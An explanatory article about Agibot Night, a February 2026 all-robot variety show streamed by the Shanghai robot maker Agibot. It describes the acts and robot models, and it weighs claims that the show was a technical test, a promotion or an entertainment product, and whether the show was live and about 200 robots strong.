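# Agibot Night: the February 2026 gala performed by more than 200 robots

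## The show of 8 February 2026 and the company behind it

Agibot Night (机器人奇妙夜 in Chinese, also translated "Robot Wonderful Night") was a variety show of about an hour in which robots danced, did magic tricks, acted in comedy sketches and walked a fashion runway. Agibot, a robot manufacturer in Shanghai, streamed it on Sunday 8 February 2026, in the run-up to the Lunar New Year. Most of the performers were humanoid robots, machines with a head, a torso and two arms arranged like a person's, usually on two legs. Five days later the company released a video of a new humanoid, the Expedition A3, doing kung fu moves. Some people call Agibot Night a technical milestone, some call it a scripted promotion, and others see it as the start of an entertainment business.

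### How the show went out

The programme began at 8 p.m. local time, according to *World's First Robot Gala Makes Its Debut* from Gasgoo, a news service that mainly covers the Chinese car industry. Agibot co-hosted the show with Qingtianzu, a robot rental platform. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to grab spotlight in '26* (2026) translates the platform's name as Qingtian Rent and describes it as a new Agibot venture with about 1,000 robots for hire across 50 cities.

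According to Reuters, the show was available on the social media platforms RedNote, Sina Weibo, TikTok and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), and on two Chinese-language television networks, HTTV and iCiTi TV. Dao Insights' *AGIBOT launch ‘world’s first large-scale, all-robot variety show’* adds the video services Mango TV and Bilibili, and the personal channel of Agibot co-founder Peng Zhihui. Xinhua, Global Times and Phoenix Satellite TV also carried it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robots Throw Kicks in Martial Arts*. Reuters reported that more than 200 robots took part and an estimated 1.4 million people watched on Douyin.

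Agibot Night took place about a week before the CCTV Spring Festival Gala, a separate show that China's state broadcaster airs on Lunar New Year's Eve. The CCTV gala has become a showcase for Chinese robot makers. Reuters reported that 16 full-size humanoids from the Hangzhou company Unitree performed in it alongside human dancers in 2025, and that less than three weeks later Unitree's founder received an invitation to a symposium chaired by President Xi Jinping. The four robot companies with places in the 2026 gala were Unitree, Galbot, Noetix and MagicLab. The state-run Securities Times reported that Agibot had opted out to concentrate its spending on research and development, though that seems slightly at odds with staging its own hour-long gala.

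In a release on the day, AGIBOT (2026) gave a different kind of reason for the timing, pointing to the festival's associations with family and social life. It presented the show as a way to move robots from being purely productive tools towards taking part in shared occasions. The German technology news site heise online supposed in *Agibot Night* (2026) that the company also wanted to make its humanoids more visible to industrial buyers.

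### The programme

Twenty-four X2 robots, humanoids about the height of a young child, opened the show with a dance in unison. Asia Business Daily described one robot in the act gliding across the stage on a wire. Gasgoo reported that the dancers moved with "zero deviation" and attributed this to group control, in which one system starts, times and positions many robots at once. Gasgoo gave no measurement, so the phrase is best read as praise for a tidy routine.

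Next was a martial arts segment that Gasgoo calls *Wulin Assembly* (*wulin* is the Chinese word for the world of martial artists), in which dozens of robots performed traditional routines. Fox News' *Robots step into the ring for the first-ever boxing match* mentions boxing and stances in the style of Shaolin, the Buddhist monastery famous for its fighting monks. According to AGIBOT, robots also did flips and rapid turns during the evening. These acts required the most balance, since a robot that kicks, spins or lands has to recover its footing within a fraction of a second.

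Robots performed card tricks with human magicians. The levitation act, pictured in heise online's report, used only robots. A robot magician made a second robot float, in a version of the old "floating maiden" illusion. In the human version, the floating partner lies still while hidden apparatus lifts them. If Agibot's version worked the same way, the magician's gestures and the timing were harder than the floating robot's part.

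In the fashion show, robots walked a runway in synchronised routines. Robots also appeared on stage with well-known consumer and lifestyle brands in segments that Agibot described as "co-branded", so part of the hour promoted other companies as well as Agibot.

Humans had larger parts in other acts. In a comedy sketch, robots exchanged lines with human actors and moved in step with them. In other sketches, several robots interacted with one another. A G2, Agibot's industrial humanoid, danced a waltz with a human partner, rolling through the dance because it has wheels instead of legs. In other group routines, human dancers performed with G2s and with the D1, a four-legged robot shaped roughly like a dog.

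One of the singers was Elf Xuan, an android from another company, AheadForm, that drew attention for its detailed, human-like facial expressions (Hoai Anh, 2026, *World’s largest humanoid robot maker hosts gala performed entirely by robots*). Reuters noted that the robots lip-synced their ballads. Moving a face and body in time with a soundtrack is a real skill in an android, but a different one from producing a song.

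Smaller parts of the show included a sign-language robot for viewers with hearing impairments and a panda robot that appeared with children, according to Asia Business Daily. Agibot also seated robots in the audience, where they waved. Heise online counted ten acts in the show, while Dao Insights counted twelve.

### The four models on stage

AGIBOT named four of its model lines in its account of the show. Each comes in several versions, so the table below includes ranges. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one motorised joint. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder that swings, lifts and rotates has three. The figures come from AGIBOT's *Product Brochure* and, for the X2, also from its *Robot Specifications*.

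| Model | Build | Height | Weight | Degrees of freedom | Part in the show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Full-size humanoid, two legs | 169 cm | 63–69 kg | 23–40 | Presenting, interacting with people |
| X2 | Half-size humanoid, two legs | 131 cm | 33–39 kg | 25–31 | Opening dance, acts that showed off mobility |
| G2 | Industrial humanoid, wheels | 122.5–179.5 cm, adjustable | 185 kg | 26 | Waltz, group dances with humans |
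| D1 | Four-legged robot | – | 15–64 kg | – | Group dances with humans, presentations |

The A2 is designed as a receptionist and presenter. The better-equipped version, the A2 Ultra, has cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and it can find its own way around an exhibition hall and answer visitors' questions. A cheaper version, the A2 Lite, has fewer joints, and Agibot markets it specifically for performances, with ready-made routines that include tai chi and drumming. The AGIBOT brochure lists a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second for both versions, which is slower than an ordinary human stroll.

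The X2 can go faster, up to about 1.8 metres per second, although Agibot recommends no more than 0.8 for daily use. It weighs little more than half as much as an A2 and has a flexible shell, both of which are useful in a performer that may fall over. Its battery lasts about two hours of steady walking at half a metre per second. The company gives no figure for dancing, which presumably drains it sooner. Agibot sells the X2 for entertainment, education and research.

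The G2 is only loosely humanoid. It has a head, a jointed waist and two arms of seven joints each, but RBTX's *AGIBOT G2*, a vendor's datasheet, describes it as a "wheeled dual-arm robot". The base can move sideways and turn on the spot, which substitutes fairly well for footwork in a waltz. The G2 normally works in factories and warehouses, where it needs force control to fit a component into a slot without breaking it. This means that the robot regulates how hard its arms push as well as where its hands go. Force control also makes it less dangerous for the 185-kilogram robot to touch a human dancer.

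D1 is a family of four-legged robots. The heaviest models carry loads of up to 50 kilograms and inspect industrial sites. According to the AGIBOT brochure, uses for the 15-kilogram D1 Pro include paid rentals and group performances, and its abilities include doing backflips and standing on its hind legs.

### Agibot

Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui, both former employees of the Chinese technology company Huawei, founded Agibot in Shanghai in February 2023. Its Chinese name is Zhiyuan. Deng, the chairman and chief executive, had led Huawei's computing products division. Peng, the president and chief technology officer, is much better known. He joined Huawei in 2020 through a scheme for recruiting exceptional young engineers, and he gained an online following for his home-made inventions, including a self-driving bicycle. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) reports more than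 a dozen funding rounds and lists the internet group Tencent and the carmakers BYD and SAIC among the investors. Reuters' *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year, sources say* reports that Agibot rose to wider prominence after President Xi inspected its robots in April 2025.

Agibot describes its field as embodied intelligence, the industry's name for AI that senses and acts through a physical body. AGIBOT's *The First Hong Kong Embodied AI Industry Summit* (2026) contrasts it with AI that stays "behind screens". A robot receptionist, for example, has to answer questions as a chatbot does, but it also has to cope with a slippery floor. The company's main lines have Chinese names: Yuanzheng ("Expedition", the A series), Lingxi (the X series) and Jingling ("Genie", the G series). It also sells the D1 robots, robotic hands and a cleaning robot. The Expedition A3 in the kung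 fu video belongs to the A series, and Agibot now bills it as a "silicon-based star born for the stage".

By the time of the show, Agibot was mass-producing its robots. AGIBOT (2025) had announced its 5,000th mass-produced humanoid in December 2025, a total made up of 1,742 robots of the A series, 1,846 of the X series and 1,412 of the G series. The 200-odd robots of Agibot Night equalled about 4 per cent of that total. The research firm Omdia, whose figures Hoai Anh cites, put Agibot's shipments for 2025 at 5,168 humanoids out of roughly 13,000 worldwide, more than any other maker. AGIBOT (2026) dated its 15,000th robot to June 2026, and the company marked the delivery of its 20,000th that September, though these later milestones count "robots" and the earlier one counted humanoids. Revenue for 2025 was 1.05 billion yuan, and a planned share listing in Hong Kong looked likely to slip past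 the end of 2026, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026).

### Scripted, autonomous and teleoperated robots

Much of the disagreement about Agibot Night is about who or what chose the robots' movements. A scripted robot follows movements that somebody fixed in advance. With Agibot's A2 Lite, for example, the user arranges a performance on a screen by dragging blocks, each standing for an action, into order. The user also sets the robot's expressions, tone of voice, walking speed and position, and how long each part lasts. The robot then carries out the same sequence each time, whatever the audience.

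An autonomous robot chooses its actions from what it senses. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Agibot showed a robot that played table tennis. Agibot said the robot tracks the ball, predicts its path and moves to meet it, adjusting as it moves. The strokes depend on where the opponent sends the ball, so no one could have choreographed them beforehand.

A teleoperated robot is steered from a distance by a person who makes the choices. On the same stand, Agibot had a boxing robot that copied an operator's movements with very little delay. The operator decided when to punch, but the robot had to coordinate its whole body to reproduce the punch with limbs of a different length and weight.

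All three terms describe how a robot's movements are chosen, not how hard they are to carry out. A two-legged robot in a fully scripted dance still has to sense that it is tipping and correct itself many times a second, or it will fall. An "autonomous" robot may be doing something undemanding, such as rolling around a chair. A robot can also be scripted in some respects and autonomous in others. The AGIBOT brochure describes how an X2 Ultra can guide visitors around an exhibition. Staff edit its talk and gestures ahead of time, but the robot plans a new route itself when something blocks the way.

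The categories are hard to tell apart by watching a stage performance. AGIBOT wrote of "real-time alignment between human movement and robotic motion" in the dances with human partners. That description would fit a robot that watches its partner and follows, but also one that runs through fixed steps beside a trained dancer who keeps time with it. Similarly, a sketch could work because the human actors know exactly when the robot will deliver its next line. The difference would show if a partner suddenly stopped halfway through the waltz. An autonomous G2 could wait or adapt, while a scripted one would continue to the next figure unless its collision sensors stopped it.

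## Three views of what the show proved

Viewers who cannot tell whether a waltz is scripted or autonomous have to judge Agibot Night largely by what stage performances can show in general, and people disagree about that. Agibot presented the show as a public test that its robots passed. Sceptical roboticists and analysts think a rehearsed routine on a prepared stage tests very few of the abilities a working robot needs. Others, including some of Agibot's own managers, treat entertainment as a use in its own right, since people pay to watch robots perform.

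### A test in public

In a company release on the day of the show, Agibot's chief marketing officer, Qiu Heng, called it a milestone because embodied intelligence was "moving from laboratory experimentation into real-world social and cultural settings". He described the performances as a "real-world test of stability, consistency, and system-level coordination" among many robots working at once.

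Qiu did not explain why a variety show should count as a test, but the reasoning was probably that the robots had to perform difficult flips, turns and kicks and keep them up. A company making a short video can film a flip twenty times and publish the best attempt, which is much harder to do with an hour-long programme if it is broadcast live. But the hour is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because more than 200 robots shared ten or twelve acts, and most of them probably performed for only a few minutes each.

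The number of robots makes the test harder. Suppose each of the 24 X2s in the opening dance had a 1 per cent chance of falling or dropping out, independently of the others. The chance of all 24 finishing would be 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 per cent, so roughly one performance in five would go wrong. To bring that down to one in a hundred, each robot could fail only about once in 2,400 performances. Putting dozens of robots on stage together therefore requires much more dependable machines than showing one. Engineers also have fewer ways to rescue a robot on stage than in a laboratory, where, as Fox News pointed out, they can pause a machine and adjust it.

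AGIBOT added that the show was mainly meant to demonstrate several types of robot working consistently at the same time, rather than individual technical breakthroughs. The company took this consistency as a sign of maturity in manufacturing and supply chains. This is probably the strongest part of its argument. Engineers can tune a single prototype by hand until it dances, but for two dozen X2s to do the same dance without being tuned individually, the factory has to make them nearly alike, down to the amount of play in their joints.

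Chinese media repeated the argument and in places extended it. *Chinese robotics firm unveils world-first humanoid machines at gala event* (2026), from the state broadcaster's international arm, CGTN, described "a significant leap" from laboratory settings to social interaction and entertainment, which is nearly Qiu's own sentence. *Humanoid robotics firms shift toward consumer and cultural ventures* (2026), from the state news agency, Xinhua, called the show a "stress test" for robots in "complex, unpredictable environments". Gasgoo also wrote of a stress test, and said the show confirmed robots' potential for "real-time improvisation", which Agibot's own release had not mentioned. None of the three outlets gave measurements or an independent engineer's assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence for Qiu's claim.

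Agibot has maintained this position since. In July 2026 Yao Maoqing, a partner and senior vice-president, said that embodied intelligence would move that year from technological validation to large-scale commercial use, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Yao's claim was about the whole industry, so one gala can be only a small part of the evidence for it.

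What the show proved also depends a lot on what "real-world" means. A theatre is real in the sense that people are watching and a fall would embarrass the company, but roboticists usually reserve the term for places that nobody has arranged to suit the robot.

### What a stage leaves out

Reuters called Agibot Night a "promotional stunt". It noted that Chinese manufacturers were pitching their robots' song-and-dance skills to customers, investors, government officials and the general public, and that Agibot was planning a share listing. A promotional show can still be a hard test, but Agibot chose which abilities to show. The sceptics' main argument is about the abilities it didn't need to show.

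Part of the argument is that a stage is a controlled environment. Hong Liu, an associate researcher at the Fudan Development Institute in Shanghai, makes this point about the CCTV gala in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (2026), but it also applies to Agibot Night. Liu writes that an "engineering gap" remains before robots can cope with open settings, where they meet conditions that nobody prepared them for. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* lists the advantages of the CCTV stage: a flat floor with plenty of grip, steady humidity and airflow, no weather, preset lighting and music synchronised to the millisecond. Agibot's robots presumably had most of these too.

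In a statement reported by the Taipei Times (2026), Georg Stieler, head of robotics and automation at a technology consultancy, said that the robots at the CCTV gala had trained for their routine "hundreds or thousands of times" and that "you could not just tell them to change direction". He described the dances as imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, plus a controller that keeps it balanced. He thought they involved "very little environmental perception". Such a robot can sense that it is tipping over but may not detect a chair in its way. It also doesn't need judgement, because the choreographer has already made the decisions. Stieler concluded that the dances showed little about whether a robot would be reliable in an unstructured place, which he considered a prerequisite for factory work.

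Some robot makers are also cautious. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks homes differ too much for a single robot "brain" to cope with them all easily. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), he expects robots to be in use sooner in factories and on guided tours, where the surroundings change less. Wang and Stieler agree that variety is the obstacle, but they differ somewhat on factories. If a factory is orderly enough to resemble a stage, success on stage is better evidence that robots can work there.

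Sceptics also question what humanoids can do with their hands. Five weeks before Agibot Night, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work. He did not count dancing in a static environment with "exactly the same set of moves each time". Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and later a company he founded sold thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body, many of them to factories. He complained that the grasping in companies' videos was painfully slow, that in-person demonstrations of handling objects all relied on teleoperation, and that the robots could not get up by themselves after a fall.

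Brooks's list was too sweeping in places. For example, he wrote that humanoids' batteries last minutes rather than hours, while Agibot rates the X2 for about two hours of steady walking. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. But humanoid companies have set the same standard for themselves. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* explains that they justify the human shape by saying such a robot could do existing manual jobs without changes to the workplace. To do that, it would need to be roughly as good with its hands as a person, and a dance doesn't show that it is.

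Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is easier for a robot than most jobs because "the floor doesn't do anything." A robot can predict quite well how a hard floor will respond to its foot. It is harder to predict how a bag of crisps will change shape as the fingers close on it, or how a full glass of water will behave. In the same article, Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. A robot's backflip looks like a great achievement because acrobatics are very difficult for humans, while picking up a Coke can looks easy but is very hard for a robot.

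Robots are getting better at using their hands, however. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 manipulation tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten, though its robot succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a human.

None of these roboticists and analysts was assessing Agibot Night itself, so their case against it rests partly on analogy. The analogy fits the opening dance and the martial arts well. It is less certain for the waltz and for the card tricks, which may have required robots to handle objects, and AGIBOT did not explain how the robots performed either.

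### The show as a product

Agibot and the sceptics both treat the show as evidence about whether robots can do something else, usually work. In The World of Chinese's *Dance Dance Revolution* (2026), Kairi, who runs a RedNote account about the robotics industry, describes robots as part of the service industry. She says dancing robots provide "emotional value", a phrase robot companies also use for the pleasure or comfort a machine gives people, and she thinks this is enough to justify their existence.

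Her case depends on people paying for this pleasure. Kairi says that performing robots have become a main source of profit for robotics companies, and The World of Chinese cites a report that most of the 10,000-odd humanoids Unitree and Agibot sold in 2025 went into cultural and entertainment performances. If that is right, entertainment was the main use of the two companies' humanoids that year, so it seems odd to dismiss it as a distraction from real work. Kairi is not a neutral observer, because she has worked closely with robot companies on events, but that work also puts her in a position to know who is hiring robots.

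For an entertainer, a script is not a weakness. Audiences don't think less of a ballet because the dancers know the steps, and a robot that improvised in the middle of a 24-robot formation would disrupt it. Xinhua reported that robots got laughs by acting embarrassed and confused, and took this as a display of "nascent emotional intelligence". Somebody may well have designed that body language, so it is weak evidence of emotional intelligence, but the comedy still works as entertainment if the audience laughs.

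Some artists make a related argument. In *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?*, Li and Li (2026) interviewed Fang Zhenghua, the choreographer of a Chengdu dance crew that reached the final of *America's Got Talent* with Unitree robots. Fang called robots potential "creative partners on stage and a new medium for artistic expression". A choreographer who sees them this way will care about what they add to a dance, and not much about whether they could also pack boxes.

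Dao Insights reported that Agibot also planned to keep using the show after 8 February as long-term "IP" (intellectual property), through tours and commercial licensing. According to Xinhua, Agibot announced that large song-and-dance theatres, performance centres and science museums intended to buy the rights to the whole evening and perform it regularly. This could work a little like selling a film, because the routines take a lot of effort to create but can presumably be copied to a second set of X2s as files. However, Agibot reported only intentions to buy, not signed contracts, and did not name the venues.

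Agibot's managers make this argument alongside the one about testing. Qiu has said that the human form can "deliver both functional and emotional value simultaneously", and AGIBOT lists entertainment and commercial performances among eight target uses for its robots, next to manufacturing and logistics. Deng Taihua distinguished the two kinds of value more explicitly at the company's partner conference in April 2026. According to datayuan (2026), in *APC2026智元合作伙伴大会成功举行 共启具身智能生产力新时代*, he described a robot's ability to move as its basic intelligence and named two higher kinds: interaction, which provides emotional value, and work, which provides labour value. In Deng's terms, Agibot Night showed a lot of movement, some interaction and very little work.

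### Common ground

That is close to what the more moderate sceptics think. Stieler denied that stage performance shows industrial robustness, but in the same statement he said a key sign of progress was that companies can now run "large numbers of near-identical humanoids in synchronized motion" with stable gaits. He was talking about the CCTV gala, but his point also fits Qiu's release. Liu also thinks that robots have gone from being able to move to moving stably, and that they have improved at closed-loop control, which means measuring the result of a movement and correcting it as they go.

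Someone could reasonably believe that Agibot Night tested balance, manufacturing consistency and coordination, revealed little about the robots' perception or use of their hands, and was good entertainment. Calling it a promotion is consistent with all of this. A touring version would both sell tickets and advertise the robots, much as a carmaker's racing team does.

Some of the stronger statements conflict. Gasgoo wrote of improvisation, while Stieler described robots that could not change direction on request. If the robots at Agibot Night were like the ones Stieler described, Gasgoo was wrong. Qiu's claim that humanoids are leaving the laboratory also does not mean that they are ready for ordinary jobs, since they could be leaving it only to perform in theatres.

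### Where they part

Agibot called the show the world's first large-scale live event "fully led by humanoid robots", while CGTN wrote that humanoids performed "almost entirely" by themselves. Agibot's own argument depends on its description more than the other views do, and especially on the word "live". If Agibot recorded and edited the acts beforehand, the production team could have removed a fall, and the show would be a much weaker test of the robots. It would lose little as entertainment, since audiences are happy to watch recordings.

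It is also unclear how much the robots decided for themselves. According to an unnamed executive in Caixin Global (2025), only a handful of show robots are really autonomous, and the rest are scripted or teleoperated. Qiu's claims about stability and coordination could be true even if most of Agibot Night was scripted. Gasgoo's claims about perception and decision-making are true only if the robots chose what to do in at least a few acts.

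One clean performance, even by an impressive number of robots, is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If each robot had a 12 per cent chance of failing during a dance, a group of 24 would still get through it without a mishap about once in twenty attempts. A flawless night therefore can't quite rule out a failure rate far too high for a factory. It would help to know how often the robots fell in rehearsal, how many spares were waiting backstage, and how the same robots did on the tenth night.

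The disagreement about whether stage skills transfer to work is partly about how robots learn. Chen Zihao, a choreographer who works with humanoids, told The World of Chinese that once robots are coordinated and fluid enough, they will be able to do "all kinds of tasks". Kairi agrees, and adds that dancing generates data for training them. Brooks would say that this is the wrong data. In his essay on dexterity, he criticises companies for trying to teach robots manual skills from videos of human hands, because the videos leave out force and touch. Dance recordings are even less useful for teaching a robot a manual task such as opening a jar.

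The case for robots as entertainers depends on demand lasting after the novelty fades. Chen Yanxi, who works for a robot financing and leasing company in Beijing, expects people to keep booking robot performances, but told The World of Chinese that buying large numbers of robots and living off rentals alone is unrealistic in the long term. Licensing a whole show, as Agibot plans to do, is a different business from renting out robots by the day, but it would need theatres that can fill their seats with people who have already seen robots dance.

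## Was it live, led by robots, the first of its kind and 200 strong?

AGIBOT described the show as a live world first that was "fully led by humanoid robots", and the number of robots is given as more than 200. Independent reports support some of these claims better than others.

### How many robots performed

The number seems to come from Agibot's publicity before the show. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaozhi Weekly*, the company promised an "all-robot" format in which more than 200 robots would handle "the entire performance and audience interaction". That count could include robots sitting in the audience. The English release on the day of the show included no number.

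Reuters wrote that the gala "employed" over 200 robots, but did not make clear whether that included the robots waving from the audience. Fox News wrote that all 200 were "on stage" and called them "humanoid robots" in a photo caption, although four-legged D1s also took part.

Robot dogs can make up much of a robot count. *作答｜机器人采访“机器人”* (母, 2026) mentions 90 humanoids and 200 robot dogs dancing at the opening of a football league in Jiangsu province, so fewer than a third of the 290 robots were humanoids. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for Agibot Night.

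As a rough estimate, the show probably needed at least 40 robots, even if the same X2s returned in every later act. The 24 X2s in the opening dance, the A2s, G2s, D1s and the android Elf Xuan were all separate machines. All 200 robots may have performed if the ones in the audience were not part of that count.

Later versions of the show suggest a number in between. In July 2026 two partners of Qingtianzu, the original's co-host, put on a ten-act version in Guiyang. 紫牛新闻's *百余机器人群舞、武术、歌曲、走秀……“机器人奇妙夜”落地贵阳* (2026) reports that it used a little over 100 robots, some of which may have worked in the 24 interactive areas around the hall instead of on stage. Much like the original's, its programme included a martial arts act and a dance by 20 X2s. A preview at a Malaysian resort that August used more than 40 robots, according to AGIBOT (2026).

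So a show of this type doesn't need 200 performers. A reasonable guess is that about 100 robots performed at Agibot Night, but anything from 40 to a little over 200 would fit the reports. The number of robots moving together at once is a better measure of coordination than the total. The largest exact figure for this is 24, in the opening dance, although "dozens" took part in the martial arts segment.

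The number of acts is also uncertain. Dao Insights counted twelve and heise online ten, but neither published a full list. They may have differed over whether to count the segments with consumer brands. Both also got the date wrong: heise online said the show took place on a Monday, and Dao Insights wrote as if it came a few days after the CCTV gala, when it came eight days before.

### The human performers

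Some reports said there were no human performers. Gizmochina described humanoids as the "sole on-stage performers and hosts", but the same article describes people dancing and doing card magic with them. Hoai Anh's headline said robots performed the gala "entirely", but her article mentions human dancers. She also wrote that all the performers were Agibot's own robots, although Elf Xuan came from AheadForm.

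Agibot probably caused some of this confusion by advertising an "all-robot" format. But its release on the day of the gala called the robots the "primary performers" and mentioned the human dancers and magicians. heise online and CGTN also allowed for human performers by using the word "almost".

People appeared in at least three acts: the waltz, the card tricks and a comedy sketch. That is at least a quarter of the programme, whether it had ten acts or twelve. Children also appeared with the panda robot. In the opening, one robot crossed the stage on a wire rather than on its own legs.

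"Led by robots" is a fair description, even though humans performed in some acts, if it means that robots hosted the show and had most of the main parts. Gizmochina reported that robots introduced segments and handled the transitions between them, with no human presenter. The word "fully" is harder to defend, because some acts needed their human performers.

The robots probably also needed human help offstage, at least as much as Agibot's newer humanoids did eight months later. In October 2026, after a dance by 110 of the newer robots, Wang Chuang, an Agibot partner and senior vice-president, told reporters that humanoids still could not walk from the storeroom to the stage, and that moving them took several people (范, 2026, *物理AI概念火热，百台人形机器人共舞刷新纪录，离真正干活还差什么？*).

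This seems to conflict with 紫牛新闻's report from Guiyang that about 100 robots got on and off the stage autonomously, for the first time in a large commercial show. Both could be true if the Guiyang robots started from the wings after people had brought them there. If Guiyang was the first show where this happened, the robots at Agibot Night either had help getting on and off or did it by themselves only in smaller numbers.

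### A live stream and a live performance

A live stream goes out to everyone at the same time, but it can show a performance recorded earlier. The producers could have filmed the whole show in one take, or filmed each act several times and joined the best versions. Viewers might not notice any difference.

There is good evidence that Agibot Night was a live stream. Agibot announced the time in advance, and Reuters reported that the company live-streamed the show. There is much less evidence that the robots were performing while it streamed, at 8 p.m. that Sunday. Agibot implied that they were when its release credited them with reliability "during the live performance". Most reports that say the same seem to rely on the company's account.

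Gizmochina wrote that the robots operated throughout the hour "without resets or performance breaks", but in a passage about what the company had emphasised. Fox News wrote that a mistake would have happened in front of a global audience, which is true only if the performance was live, but it cited no one who had been in the building. Its account of what happened on stage isn't very reliable, because it also said that G2s, which have wheels, handled the "bipedal routines".

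Hoai Anh and Fox News report that the audience consisted entirely of robots, which would have left no human spectators to say whether the performance was continuous or whether any robots fell over. Fox News used photographs of the performance from China News Service, so at least one news photographer was probably there for part of it, but the photographs could have come from a rehearsal or a recording session.

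The robots lip-synced their ballads, so part of the soundtrack was almost certainly recorded. Human singers often lip-sync on television too, and lip-syncing doesn't show whether the robots were moving live.

No report in Chinese or English appears to describe pre-recorded acts, edited footage, hidden operators or falls. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because few reporters seem to have investigated and the full recording was hard to get in some places. heise online could embed only the opening and said the rest was unavailable for copyright reasons.

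Viewers could reasonably ask whether hidden operators steered the robots, since companies have done this at promotional events before. According to Reuters, Elon Musk presented "human-directed robots" as bartenders at a 2024 event. For a dance by 24 identical robots, though, starting a stored routine on all of them would be simpler than finding 24 operators who could keep time with each other. An operator would be more useful in a sketch or a card trick, where a robot might have to wait for a human partner.

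Agibot could settle much of this by releasing uncut footage from one fixed camera and a list of falls and replacements. It published more detailed results for a six-day livestream in June 2026, when its robots worked in a tablet factory. AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99 per cent, or roughly six failures. These are the company's own figures, but they are specific enough to check against the stream. Agibot does not seem to have published anything similar for Agibot Night. The gala's stream was live, and the performance may well have been too, but nobody independent has confirmed that the performance was live.

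### Earlier robot dances

Much larger groups of robots had danced together years before Agibot Night. Swatman writes in *Watch more than 1,300 robots dance simultaneously to break a world record* that technology companies have competed since 2016 for the Guinness World Records title for the most robots dancing at once. The Chinese company Ubtech set the first record.

In August 2017, 1,069 small robots called Dobi danced in Guangzhou under a single group control system. Guinness World Records reported that the few that fell over did not count towards the total. On 1 February 2018, the Italian company TIM raised the record to 1,372 in Rome with Ubtech's Alpha 1S robots. They all danced at once, and there were more than six times as many as Agibot used eight years later.

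However, those robots were much smaller and simpler. According to Guinness World Records' *Most robots dancing simultaneously*, the Alpha 1S is just under 40 centimetres tall and has 16 degrees of freedom. The X2 is more than three times as tall and has at least nine more degrees of freedom. In each record attempt, robots of one kind performed a single routine. At Agibot Night, several kinds of robot did different things for about an hour, which required many more routines and changes between acts.

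Robots had also appeared in televised galas before. Gasgoo's *2026 Spring Festival Gala* mentions the robotic ox that Unitree brought to the CCTV gala in 2021 and its dancing humanoids in 2025. These were single acts in programmes that humans otherwise performed. Gasgoo described Agibot Night as a step from "robots performing acts" to "robots carrying an entire show", which is probably the best argument for calling it a first.

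The claim to be first still depends on several qualifications. Theme parks have long put on whole shows with mechanical figures, but these are usually fixed in place, and few people would call them humanoid robots in Agibot's sense. The words "large-scale", "live" and "fully led" exclude other possible rivals. Gasgoo also claimed that the show included the first magic performance entirely by robots, but didn't say how anyone had checked.

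Guinness records depend on how their categories are worded. In October 2026, 110 of Agibot's Expedition A3s set a record for the most humanoid robots dancing at once, according to Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* (2026). But the 1,372 robots in Rome had two arms and two legs, and Swatman called them humanoids in her article for Guinness. The newer record makes sense only if its category excludes robots as small as those in Rome.

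Agibot's claim, with all its qualifications, is probably correct. 母 still described Agibot Night as the world's first large robot gala in August 2026, and nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier variety show of that length with humanoids in most of the main parts. The number of robots was less distinctive, since Gasgoo reported that over 200 humanoids also appeared at the CCTV gala eight days later, though they shared the programme with many human performers.

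### The 1.4 million viewers

The best-known audience estimate, the 1.4 million that Reuters reported, covers only Douyin. Agibot had no immediate estimate for all platforms and channels combined, though the total was presumably higher.

Reuters did not say who made the estimate or what counted as watching. The figure could be the number of people watching at the busiest moment, or the number who opened the stream even for a few seconds, which can be many times larger.

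A gala's view count can be much higher than its number of viewers. For the CCTV gala, China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) reported 677 million viewers across platforms and 13.5 billion views on new media, or about 20 views for every viewer. If the Douyin figure really counted views, far fewer than 1.4 million people may have watched.

No total audience figure for Agibot Night seems to have appeared later. In March, Robotics and Automation News (2026) wrote that the show had streamed "to millions", but gave no figure or source. That is plausible, since Douyin alone may have accounted for 1.4 million. Adding up the platforms' figures would not give a reliable total, because someone who started on Weibo and switched to Bilibili would be counted twice.

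## How a humanoid robot learns a dance or a kung fu routine

A humanoid robot that dances on two legs has usually learned to copy a recording of a person. Engineers record the dance, fit it to the robot's body and train a program in a physics simulator to reproduce it without falling over. Then they run the program on the real robot. Researchers call this method motion tracking and the copied movement the reference motion. Their papers describe the method in detail, but Agibot has said much less about how it made the routines for Agibot Night. The tools it sells seem to work in a similar way.

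### Recording a person and fitting the movement to a robot

The most accurate recordings come from optical motion capture. For *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) dressed a dancer in a suit with 53 reflective markers, which 12 infrared cameras located 100 times a second. Software then calculated the position and angle of each part of the dancer's body.

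Video is much cheaper because it needs only one ordinary camera, but the software has to estimate three-dimensional movement from flat pictures. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) converted 197 training videos of national-level martial artists into robot movements and found that jumps caused the most trouble. The reconstructed athletes floated in the air instead of falling, and their feet sank into the floor when they landed. Earlier projects had mostly discarded clips like these and so lost the most athletic moves.

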